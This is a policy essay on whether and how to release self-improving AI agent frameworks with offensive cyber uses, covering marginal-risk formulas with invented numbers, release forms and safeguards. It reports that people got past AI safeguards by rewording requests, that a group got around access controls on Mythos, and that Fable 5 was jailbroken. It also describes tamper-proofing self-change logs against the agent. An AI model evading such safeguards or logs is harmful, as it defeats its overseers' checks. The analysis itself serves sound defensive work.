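NTIA also warned that releasing an unsafe model is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist. It pointed out that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify a restriction may appear only after the release. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some future models.

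### When small additions become a large one

The main criticism of judging releases by marginal risk is that many small increases can add up without anyone noticing. Suppose ten frameworks come out one after another, and each raises the number of successful intrusions by 10% over the level before it. Each team can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after the tenth release there are 2.6 times as many intrusions as at the start.

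*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release against the one before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning about open-weight models. Companies are nonetheless moving towards such comparisons. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six AI companies' safety policies refer to competitors' models when assessing marginal risk. Some of these policies let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

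One remedy is to keep a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. AI developers often don't specify which they use. A team could easily report both how much risk its framework adds to the tools available today and how much risk all such tools together have added since 2023.

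The second figure needs a limit to compare it with. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends setting a tolerable level of risk before measuring any additions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that increases should be expressed in absolute numbers, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. This is hard for a small team, which can estimate its own addition but has no authority to set a limit for everybody, and no public body seems to keep a running total for agent frameworks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release, which is a sensible minimum.

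### A formula with invented numbers

The added harm can be written as

*H* = *N* · *h* · *x* · *u* · *T* + *N* · (1 − *h*) · *c* · *a* · *Y* − *B*.

The first part covers hostile users, the second covers accidents, and *B* is what defenders prevent. All values in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | Incidents the release adds during the period | To be calculated |
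| *N* | Installations, with one user each | 5,000 |
| *h* | Share of users who are hostile | 3% |
| *x* | Extra intrusions per hostile user per year, compared with having no such tool | 0.5 |
| *u* | Share of hostile users who had no equivalent tool | 20% or 80% |
| *T* | Years until an equivalent appears, up to the length of the period | 1 or 0.5 |
| *c* | Share of the other users who are careless | 40% |
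| *a* | Accidents that harm outsiders, per careless user per year | 0.001 |
| *Y* | Length of the period, in years | 1 |
| *B* | Incidents that defenders prevent with the tool | Discussed below |

Three per cent of 5,000 users is 150, and at half an extra intrusion each they would carry out 75 a year. If 80% of them already had a substitute, the release would account for 15 of those intrusions, and if only 20% had one, it would account for 60. If somebody else publishes an equivalent after six months, both figures halve to 7.5 and 30.

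The other 4,850 users include 1,940 careless ones. With one accident per thousand of them each year, they add about two incidents.

That accident rate may be far too low. In AISI's test, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, although those were hacking exercises with the usual filters off. One accident per hundred careless users would mean 19 accidents, more than the 15 intrusions from hostile users. Careless use can therefore matter as much as hostile use, even if each accident does less damage.

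The formula is too simple because it assumes that anybody with an equivalent tool gains nothing from the release. A substitute cancels the added risk only if attackers know it exists, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both tools together. Williams and colleagues, who give these conditions, consider the last one unlikely to hold. An attacker might, for example, use one framework to find flaws and another to move through the victim's network. The number of accidents also grows with the number of users. A substitute offsets these accidents only if the same people would have run it just as carelessly.

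### What defenders gain

The remaining 2,910 users are neither hostile nor careless. Suppose one in a hundred of them prevents an intrusion each year by finding a flaw and getting it fixed. That is about 29 intrusions prevented a year, but defenders can have substitutes too. If 80% of them already had an equivalent tool, the release would account for only about six of the 29, compared with about 23 if 20% did.

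In this example, the release adds 15 intrusions and prevents six when substitutes are common, and adds 60 and prevents 23 when they are rare. The share of people with substitutes scales both numbers by the same factor, so it doesn't change which is larger. The same is true of lead time if it is equal for attackers and defenders. Leaving accidents aside, the release would prevent as many intrusions as it adds if about one careful user in 39 prevented an intrusion each year.

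This assumes, unrealistically, that all intrusions are equally bad and that defensive work is evenly spread. One person who gets a flaw fixed in a widely used library may protect millions of people, while most careful users will protect only themselves. A team should therefore ask whether it can give the framework first to the few defenders who protect many others.

### The input that matters most

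In the worked example, substitution has the largest effect, a factor of four, but that depends on the ranges chosen. The next table starts from the case with 15 intrusions and changes one input at a time, using wider ranges. These ranges are also invented, though the cases in earlier sections make them plausible.

| Input | Range | Intrusions added in a year | Evidence that would narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
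| Installations | 500 to 50,000 | 1.5 to 150 | Uptake of similar frameworks |
| Hostile share | 1% to 10% | 5 to 50 | Exposed consoles that also attack decoys |
| Extra intrusions per hostile user | 0.05 to 5 | 1.5 to 150 | Seized servers, and trials with and without the framework |
| Share with no equivalent | 5% to 80% | 3.75 to 60 | Direct comparison with the best free alternative |
| Time until an equivalent appears | 1 month to 1 year | 1.25 to 15 | How long others took to reproduce similar work |

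The estimates for the number of installations and for extra intrusions per hostile user have the widest ranges. The uncertainty about installations matters less, because their number multiplies accidents and defensive benefits as well as intrusions, so it mainly affects the scale of the harms and benefits. The number of extra intrusions per hostile user matters more, because it is very poorly known and can turn a beneficial release into a harmful one.

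Individual cases show how wide the range could be. Uren, a cybersecurity columnist, describes an attacker with little skill who used two AI models to break into at least 14 companies. In the case Unit 42 investigated, none of the agent's own documented attacks succeeded. The formula needs the difference between the number of intrusions a person manages with AI and the number the same person would have managed without it, and neither case shows the second number. Investigators could estimate the difference if they recovered an attacker's records from before and after the switch to a framework. A team could also hire people of different skill levels to attack a practice network, give half of them the framework, and compare the results.

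Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), at the non-profit SaferAI and elsewhere, built a much more detailed version of this calculation in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of attack, estimating the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage for each. They estimated that the AI of the time increased the total risk in seven of the nine, and no single factor explained most of the increase. The experts they consulted disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities.

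Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and that caution applies even more to a formula with ten symbols and invented inputs. The calculation is useful because two people who disagree about a release can use it to find which number they disagree about.

A team that wants better starting values can use the approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which estimates the risk without language models from historical rates, incident reports and expert review. The researchers also tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they asked him to check. A team could easily copy this test, and a reviewer who approves the false numbers is probably approving the others too readily.

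### What a scaffold adds when users bring their own model

Most frameworks come without a model, and nearly all the danger may lie in the model. Researchers can test this with ablations, experiments that change one part at a time, by running several models with several frameworks.

The largest differences appear when a specialised scaffold replaces a general one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from a small version of SWE-bench, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with a scaffold made for programming and 34% with a general-purpose one. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, respectively.

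Good scaffolds differ much less from one another. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran seven scaffolds, including Hermes and OpenClaw, with ten models on 274 realistic work tasks. For nine of the models, the best scaffold beat the worst by 5 to 9.5 points out of 100. The choice of model made more difference, with the best model scoring 11 to 15 points above the worst on each of the five better scaffolds.

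The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, which the researchers ran locally, scored 65 with the best scaffold and 26 with the worst. It scored at least 58 with each of the five best scaffolds. A poor scaffold can greatly lower a small model's score, but a hostile user can already choose from several public scaffolds that work well.

Stronger models also seem to depend less on the scaffold. In Yao and colleagues' tests, models with higher average scores varied less from one scaffold to another. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports a similar pattern for programming. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% across scaffolds, and Claude Opus's only from 73.2% to 77.6%, even though the Opus figures combine two versions of the model. The scaffold can still affect whether a strong model finishes a job. In Yao and colleagues' study, the share of tasks that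 the strongest model completed in full varied by nine points across scaffolds.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold changed GPT-4o's score by four tasks out of 15, but random variation alone could account for about two. *Mingbird* (2026) cites firmer evidence from Starace's preregistered study of three scaffolds and five models, in which the scaffold changed a model's score by up to 28 points.

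*MedicalHarness* (2026) gives a method for dividing the credit among the model, the scaffold, how well they fit together, and chance. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results can serve as an example: Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19% with the starting scaffold and 59.5% with the improved one, while o3-mini scored 23% and 33%.

The four scores average 33.6. Scores with the improved scaffold average 12.6 points above that, and Claude's scores average 5.6 points above it. Claude with the improved scaffold scores 7.6 points more than these two advantages together would predict. Squaring these three differences and dividing each square by the sum of the squares attributes 64% of the variation to the scaffold, 13% to the model and 23% to the fit between them. Because there is only one score for each pair, the method can't show how much of the variation is due to chance.

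The scaffold looks very important here mostly because the starting scaffold was so basic. Hostile users would be switching from Hermes or something similar, so a team should include the best free alternative in its own test. It should run both frameworks several times, with a leading closed model and an open-weight one, on programming and practice hacking tasks. If the new framework wins by only a few points, most hostile users already have a substitute.

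### Do scaffolds matter to real attackers?

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Technical skill and the number of attack techniques predicted risk only weakly, and risk did not clearly differ between people who used a chatbot and people who used a coding agent. Guru and colleagues conclude that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, which means building a scaffold that lets the model carry out one stage of an attack after another.

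Their numbers support a narrower conclusion. The best marker they measured was lateral movement from one computer to others. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The claim about orchestration rests mainly on one espionage group and a forecast that others will follow. That group scored the maximum of 100 using 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used.

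The group also shows that a capable attacker needs little from a new release. It built its system from Claude Code and open-source testing tools, which were easy to get. A published framework would make more difference to people who could not have put those parts together. They probably have fewer substitutes for it, but they may also do less with it.

### Do open-weight models make restriction pointless?

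Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that trying to keep dangerous models from attackers is "an unwinnable battle". An attacker who broke into 14 companies used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and said he had permission to test the systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, they flagged only ten violations, and he got round each by rewording the request. Uren thinks a model running on the attacker's own computer could now do the same work. He would rather governments focus on improving security.

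Uren is probably right about routine hacking, and better security is worthwhile in any case. But a restriction can still give defenders more time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and AISI's estimate for cyber tasks is 4 to 7 months. In the worked example, a six-month difference amounts to between 7.5 and 30 intrusions. The delay helps much less if defenders don't use it to fix anything.

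The best open-weight models are also hard to run. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest ones need a lot of computing power and expertise, so well-resourced attackers benefit most. This difficulty offers only limited protection, because anybody can pay a company to host the model, as the Hermes operator did with DeepSeek.

Uren's argument is about models, and it applies differently to publishing a framework. Better free models make misuse of a released framework harder to stop, because its users depend less on a provider that could refuse them. They would make withholding the framework pointless only if equally good frameworks were also free, which can be tested by comparing it directly with the free ones.

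### How well the comparison with bug finders holds up

Much of the evidence on what happens after a release comes from fuzzers, cyber reasoning systems and attack toolkits, which self-improving frameworks resemble in some important ways but not others.

Bug finders and agents that get better at programming are both dual-use, since they help attackers and defenders alike. This comparison holds even if a programming agent is not considered a security tool, because the Italian and Swiss warnings list what appears to be an ordinary agent scaffold alongside the attack frameworks.

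**Copying.** AFL and ARTEX both outlived their original repositories, and a self-improving framework would too. A copy of the framework also needs a model to run, which a fuzzer doesn't, but this matters less as open-weight models improve.

A framework without an installer would put people off, as ATLANTIS did. A determined user with a coding agent's help might be delayed by only a few days, but the missing installer should still deter many of the careless users, who cause the accidents.

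The comparison may understate the risk from gains that compound. An unchanged fuzzer needs exponentially more computing power to find each new flaw, while a framework could reduce the computing power it needs by improving its own search.

Security work suits this kind of improvement unusually well. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) explain that an agent usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, and that the potential profit can pay for many attempts. They gave an agent eight hours on one H100 processor or the equivalent, which would cost $24 at $3 an hour, to improve itself without outside help. Its success rate on a set of beginners' hacking exercises rose by more than 40% relative to its starting rate.

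But such gains tend to run out. Wei and colleagues found that extra attempts and longer sessions helped less and less. Attackers also can't practise freely on a live system that locks them out after a few failures, although they can often practise on a copy. So far the evidence points to a quick early improvement rather than endless acceleration. Even that would make a test of the framework as released misleading, so the team should let it improve for as long as an attacker could keep it running before measuring what it can do.

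**Gains that carry over to new models.** Unlike a fuzzer, a scaffold can also make other models more capable, as Mendel's did with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But in the ablations, stronger models depended less on their scaffolds. If next year's model does as well with any good free scaffold as with the released one, the release did not cause the improvement. Nobody can know this at the time of release, so the team should repeat its comparison whenever a much better model appears. If the result is bad, it will be too late to withdraw the code, but the team could still hold back the next version.

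Comparing self-improving agents with AFL and Metasploit may also overstate the agents' risk, because developers built those tools to find or exploit flaws, while most self-improving loops only raise scores on programming tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains carried over unevenly even between two programming tests, so they may carry over less well to hacking. However, a user can replace the programming tests with hacking exercises, much as Wei and colleagues did. A framework that makes the tests easy to replace therefore deserves a higher risk estimate than one tied to a single kind of task.

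**Stronger private tools.** The existence of a stronger private tool lowers the marginal risk of a release only for attackers who can use that tool. AI companies and some governments have better systems than anything a research group is likely to publish, but the man who broke into 14 companies had no access to an AI company's internal models. The release probably does add little for a state with its own tools, though Turla's use of Metasploit shows that even such a group may want a public tool to hide its identity.

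Private tools can also reduce the harm if their owners use them to find flaws and get them fixed before attackers have comparable tools. Anthropic is attempting this with Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to a powerful model. A team can count on this protection only for software whose maintainers get such help and have time to release the fixes.

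## Choosing the form of release and preparing for misuse

A team that has estimated the marginal risk of its framework has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It can start with a form of release that it can withdraw, such as a hosted service, and publish the code later. Once the code is published, the team can't take it back, because copies stay in circulation.

### Seven forms of release

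*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges AI systems on a scale of six levels from fully closed to fully open. More open systems are easier for outsiders to study but harder for their developers to control. The table adapts this idea to agent frameworks, with the most closed form first.

| Form | What it prevents | What it costs defenders and researchers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
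| Paper only | Use of the team's own code | They can't run the tool or check the results | Others write their own version |
| Hosted service | Changes to the code, and use that nobody can see | They depend on the host and can't look inside | Users get round the safeguards, or the host shuts down |
| Gated access | Use by people the team hasn't checked | Small or unknown groups wait, or never get in | Accounts or copies leak |
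| Delayed release | Misuse during the delay | Everybody waits | Nobody uses the time, or someone else publishes first |
| Release without a key part | Easy use of the missing part | They can't reproduce every result | Users rebuild the part |
| Full release, containment on by default | Many accidents | Some extra set-up | Anyone can remove the containment |
| Full release without containment | Nothing | Very little, except for maintainers who receive careless reports | Careless users have no protection from mistakes |

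An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested releasing a paper first, then a hosted version, and then the model's weights once developers understand the risks better.

Google released AlphaEvolve only as a paper, and others soon wrote open versions. Leaving out a key part may have worked better for SATAN, whose developers withheld their more intrusive tools in 1995. Metasploit, which made working exploits easy to use, didn't appear until 2003. But individual exploits circulated in the meantime, so SATAN's developers deserve little credit for the eight-year gap.

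Solaiman calls gated downloads unreliable because a developer can't see whether approved users pass the files on. Stability AI, for example, first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

### A delay: GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains the "staged release" that OpenAI chose instead. OpenAI published four increasingly large versions over nine months, leaving time between releases to study their risks and benefits.

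Researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's outside partners, asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's writing was. The medium model scored 6.07 out of 10, the next size up 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase between the two largest models as a reason to release the largest. Another partner showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it published the largest model.

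In August, OpenAI had warned that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the second-largest model, could change its plan to release the largest. This was an early attempt to set a condition for the next stage of release, but it was vague because OpenAI didn't specify how much misuse would change the plan.

People still disagree about whether OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 was worthwhile. Clark (2024), who worked on the release, looks back on it in *Import AI 375*. The misuses that OpenAI predicted did happen, but mostly years later and with much better models. Clark suspects that withholding GPT-2 encouraged others to build and publish similar models to prove OpenAI wrong. That is plausible, but nobody can know how many would have appeared anyway. He estimates that the cost of training such a model fell from about $50,000 to $250 in five years, so OpenAI couldn't have kept the technology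 scarce for long.

In 2025 OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution". Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagreed. Brundage replied that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He also objected to the idea that developers should keep releasing models unless they have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

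Brundage seems to have the better argument. In February 2019 nobody knew how people would use GPT-2, and waiting nine months for the largest version did the public little harm. Delaying a good bug finder would do more harm, because defenders would go without it too. A team that delays should therefore use the time, for example to get the flaws it has found fixed, and should announce in advance which findings would extend the delay.

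### A gate: Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to make the model generally available.

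Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a flaw in FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Maintainers had fixed both by the time of the announcement. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a description of the flaw but doesn't reveal it. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that the company had written it by April. A small team can publish hashes of its own findings for free.

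By 2 June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Choosing members with this much reach makes sense, because each one that fixes its software protects many others. But Anthropic expected the head start to be temporary, with many other companies having similar models within 6 to 12 months.

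SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group from a private online forum got past the model's access restrictions on the day it was announced. Fortune (2026) reports that one member was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and that the group guessed the model's location from details hackers had taken from another company. The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks later. CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, puts the group at three people and reports that Anthropic has since revoked their access.

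A team planning gated access should therefore check contractors as carefully as customers, and never rely on an address being hard to guess. A gated service is also better than a gated download, because Anthropic could not have taken back a downloaded copy. Cobalt Strike's seller checked its buyers too, but cracked copies kept working.

### A recall: Claude Fable 5

In June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a similar model with safeguards that blocked cyber work useful to both attackers and defenders. The timing was odd because on 2 June, at most ten days before the release, Anthropic had written that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had the robust safeguards that such a release would need.

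On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its more restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell who was covered, so it switched both models off for everybody, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) suggests that the government was reacting to a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards. Anthropic had seen the method find only a few minor flaws that were already known and argued, with an obvious interest in the conclusion, that other public models could find them too.

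Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and that Fable 5 returned the next day. According to RANE (2026), Anthropic also announced that some routine coding and debugging would go from Fable 5 to an older model, Opus 4.8.

ARTEX kept spreading after its developer deleted it, whereas Anthropic almost immediately withdrew a model that had hundreds of millions of users. Such control over access can also hurt honest users, who in this case lost the model for nearly three weeks and then got a weaker one for some of their ordinary work.

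### The function without the tool: OSS Scanner

Hosting also lets a developer give people a tool's results without letting them operate it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises Shevlane's work on "structured access", in which a developer offers abilities through a controlled interface so that it can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only specific results, such as a patch or an alert, and never instruct the model.

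Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects, launched on 8 October, follows this approach. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Launches Free AI Vulnerability Scanner for Open-Source Projects* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A core maintainer of the project applies through the scanner's public GitHub page, giving a contact address and a link to the code.
2. The maintainer also supplies a set-up file for a container with everything the project needs to run.
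3. An AI agent searches the project for vulnerabilities inside that container, with no internet access.
4. The maintainer receives the reports by email. One setting turns them off.

A user can't ask the scanner to attack somebody else's website, because there is nowhere to type the request. The reports still need protection, since a thief who read a maintainer's email would get a list of unfixed flaws. Reports are encrypted only if the maintainer asks.

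Anthropic's staff check its ordinary vulnerability reports before sending them, but can't keep up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 possible flaws found in six months, of which staff had reviewed about 6,000. These had led to 584 published security advisories by 2 October. The new scanner skips the human check, so its reports arrive sooner and maintainers do the checking, as curl's team did with its 45 claims. Because the reports may contain false alarms, Anthropic doesn't set its usual 90-day deadline for publishing them.

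Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service for projects that already keep up with serious reports. That is considerate, but it leaves out overloaded projects, which may have the most unfixed flaws. Brand-new projects usually don't qualify either. Researchers gain the least from this form of release because they can't examine the scanner or test changes to it.

Hosting is also expensive for a small team. One Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, and a team hosting a service would have to pay for many users' runs. The team could ask a foundation to run the service, or limit it to a few important projects.

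### What the code can enforce

A team that publishes its code can still decide what happens when someone runs it unchanged.

**Isolation.** If the framework refuses to start outside a container, the agent should not be able to alter that check, and there should be no setting that turns it off. Hermes's approval prompts have such a setting, and someone in a hurry will use it. Fewer people will edit the source code to remove the check, though with a coding agent's help that may take only minutes.

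**Network access** should be off by default, except for a relay to the AI model. If the agent needs extra software, the team can offer a read-only collection of packages. The agents in AISI's test could not have submitted malicious code or created fake identities over a connection that could only fetch approved files.

**Spending caps.** The program can prompt the user for a spending limit the first time it starts, and stop when spending reaches that limit. A user who runs an open-weight model at home pays no per-request fee, so the program should also limit how many hours it runs.

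**A log of every self-change** should record what changed, why, and how the new version did in its tests. If each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, an agent can't alter an old entry without breaking the chain of hashes. An agent that could write to the whole log could recalculate the chain, so a copy of the latest hash should be kept where the agent can't change it.

**Proof of ownership.** Suppose a user wants to test a bakery's website. The framework produces a random code, which the user must put in a file on that site before testing starts. A stranger couldn't add the file, but an intruder who has already taken over the site could, because the check proves control rather than permission. The check also doesn't work for devices such as printers, where users can't easily add a file, so professional testers would need another method for those.

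### Why defaults matter when anyone can remove them

None of the five safeguards will stop a determined attacker, because anyone with the source code can remove them all. One person can also publish a fork without them for everyone else to use.

Safe defaults can still prevent accidents, even if every hostile user removes the safeguards on the first day. The invented example used earlier to estimate marginal risk had 1,940 careless users and 150 hostile ones. At one accident a year per hundred careless users, the careless users would cause about 19 accidents a year. If safe defaults prevented two thirds of these, about six would remain.

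Clark's experience with GPT-2 also suggests that convenience matters. OpenAI had imagined misuse by people as skilled and well funded as itself, but much of the disruptive use came only after AI companies, including OpenAI, built very simple interfaces such as ChatGPT. Having to remove a safeguard is a small obstacle, but small obstacles put off people who aren't very interested.

However, a safeguard that annoys honest users may not last. Anthropic acknowledges that many people found Fable 5's safeguards too broad. Those people could only complain or use another model, but users of an open framework would move to a fork without the restriction and lose the other safeguards too. A spending cap hardly bothers anyone, but asking for approval before every command will probably drive users away within a week. A team should therefore ask only before the few commands that can do serious damage.

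### A plan to write before release

The developers of ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI withdrew their tools after attackers had adopted them. Before release, a team should decide which signs of misuse it will watch for and how it will respond. The thresholds below are invented examples, and each team should adjust them to the number of users it expects.

| Sign to watch for | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
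| Control panels exposed on the internet | 100, or a doubling within a month | Make the panel accept only local connections by default, and ask hosting companies to warn the owners |
| Careless vulnerability reports | Complaints from three software projects | Require a working proof before the framework writes a report |
| A break-in with the framework | One case with good evidence | Hold back the next version, publish ways to detect the tool, and inform the model provider |
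| A fork without safeguards | More downloads in a month than the official version | Find out which safeguard people dislike and make it less annoying |
| A much stronger AI model | Twice the previous lead over the best free framework on practice hacking tasks | Hold back improvements and repeat the risk estimate |

Some of these signs are easy to miss without preparation. Researchers could count ARTEX consoles because they all showed the same icon, so a team should give its control panel a recognisable mark before release. The team can then search for that mark every week with little work. The count will include honest users, but a sudden rise is still a reason to investigate.

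The team also needs a contact address for abuse reports, and at least two people should read it so that one person's absence doesn't delay an answer. The address should appear on the project page and in the messages the framework sends to other computers, where a victim may find it. The team should record each report with the time, the affected system and any logs. Someone outside the team should help decide whether a case has reached a threshold, because developers may be slow to accept that their own tool has done harm.

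Once forks exist, deleting the original or changing its licence does nothing to copies that people already have. Several other actions still work:

- The team can hold back improvements, because nobody has copied code that it hasn't published.
- It can publish detection rules, which will also catch forks that kept the original's identifying marks.
- A model provider can close an attacker's account, as OpenAI did in the Hermes case. This fails if the attacker switches to a model on their own computer.
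- Hosting companies can take down servers used in attacks, although attackers often rent new ones.
- The team can warn likely victims and tell them which weaknesses the tool looks for.

The team should usually keep the official version available as well, so that honest users don't have to rely on unofficial copies.

### Two invented releases

Tuner is a hypothetical framework that improves its own scaffold. Its developers have tested it only on coding puzzles, such as sorting a list of train times. They then replace the puzzles with practice hacking exercises and let Tuner improve for as long as an attacker could afford to run it. On these exercises, it scores one point out of 100 higher than the best free framework.

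Suppose Tuner gets 5,000 users, 150 of them hostile. Suppose also that 20% of the hostile users had no equivalent tool, and that Tuner lets each of those carry out 0.05 extra intrusions a year. The release then adds 150 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1.5 intrusions a year. Accidents should also be rare, because Tuner can solve its puzzles in a container with no network access except the relay to its model.

Tuner's developers should publish the full code with containment on by default. Several similar frameworks are already public, so withholding Tuner would deprive researchers of it and hardly slow an attacker. The developers should package Tuner themselves, with a spending cap and a log of the changes it makes to itself. Users don't need to prove they own a website, since Tuner never has to contact one.

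Seeker, another invented example, practises on live websites and saves the methods that work. It finds three times as many usable flaws as the best free tool. Suppose it has the same number of hostile users, 80% of them had no equivalent tool, and each of those gains five extra intrusions a year. The release would add 600 intrusions a year, or 300 if someone else published an equivalent after six months.

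Seeker's accidents are also worse, because every mistake affects a real system. An honest tester might type the wrong address, or Seeker might follow a link from the tester's site to someone else's. If there were one accident a year for every ten careless users, the annual total would be about 194.

Seeker could also be very useful to defenders, but most of them need to know the flaws in their own software, which they can learn without having Seeker's code. Its developers should publish a paper that gives the general method and overall results but leaves out the saved attack methods. They could then offer a hosted service to vetted maintainers, starting with those whose software protects the most people. The proof-of-ownership check would run on the developers' server, where users can't delete it. Before announcing anything, the developers should report the flaws Seeker has already found.

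Different test results would change these answers. If Tuner had beaten the best free framework by 20 points on the hacking exercises, its developers should at least delay the release and give defenders a head start. If Seeker were no better than free tools, restricting it would mostly inconvenience defenders. Its developers could then publish the code, but they should leave out the part that contacts live websites, because Seeker could still cause accidents of its own even if similar tools were already available.

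## Norms and laws that could govern release

Hardly any existing rules were written for frameworks like Tuner, the hypothetical one that practises on coding puzzles. Existing rules mostly cover single flaws, sales of hacking tools, or AI models, rather than free frameworks released without a model. The developers of Seeker, which practises on live websites, would have more rules to check, especially in criminal law. For each rule, a team needs to know whether it applies to published code and to self-improving frameworks, and whether it has worked where people have tried it.

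### Coordinated disclosure

In the 1990s many software makers ignored private reports of flaws, so some researchers posted full details on public mailing lists. This put pressure on the makers, but attackers could read the lists too. Coordinated disclosure developed as a compromise. The finder reports the flaw privately and sets a date for publishing it, whether or not it is fixed by then. The CERT Coordination Center adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, later made 90 days the best-known deadline.

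Since 2021 Project Zero has also given users time to install a fix. Suppose it reports a flaw in a photo viewer on 1 March. If the maker has no fix after 90 days, Project Zero publishes the details on 30 May. If the maker releases a fix on 20 May, Project Zero waits another 30 days and publishes the details on 19 June.

The practice has worked reasonably well for single flaws. Mitra and Ransbotham found that attacks started sooner and spread further when a flaw became public immediately, which supports the private period. But deadlines depend on somebody having time to write the fix. AI tools now find flaws so fast that Anthropic sets no deadline for its scanner's unchecked reports, and the curl project handles its less serious flaws in public.

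Coordinated disclosure doesn't work for tools because it depends on someone being able to fix the problem. OpenSSL's maintainers can patch a flaw reported to them, but the developer of a better bug finder would have to notify the maintainers of every program it could search, and no patch would make the tool harmless. A team can still report the flaws its tool has already found, as OSS-Fuzz does under its 90-day rule, and give defenders an early copy, as SATAN's developers did with CERT. But the norm doesn't cover when, or whether, to publish the tool itself.

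### Export controls on intrusion software

The most ambitious attempt to regulate the tools themselves came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 countries agree on which goods and technologies should need an export licence. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) explains that Britain and France got "intrusion software" added to the control list in 2013, after the Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western surveillance programs.

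A program counts as intrusion software if it meets two conditions:

- Its developers designed or modified it to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections.
- It extracts data, or changes how another program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside.

The control covered products that generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, such as Hacking Team's surveillance system, and the technology for developing such software. It didn't cover the intrusion software itself.

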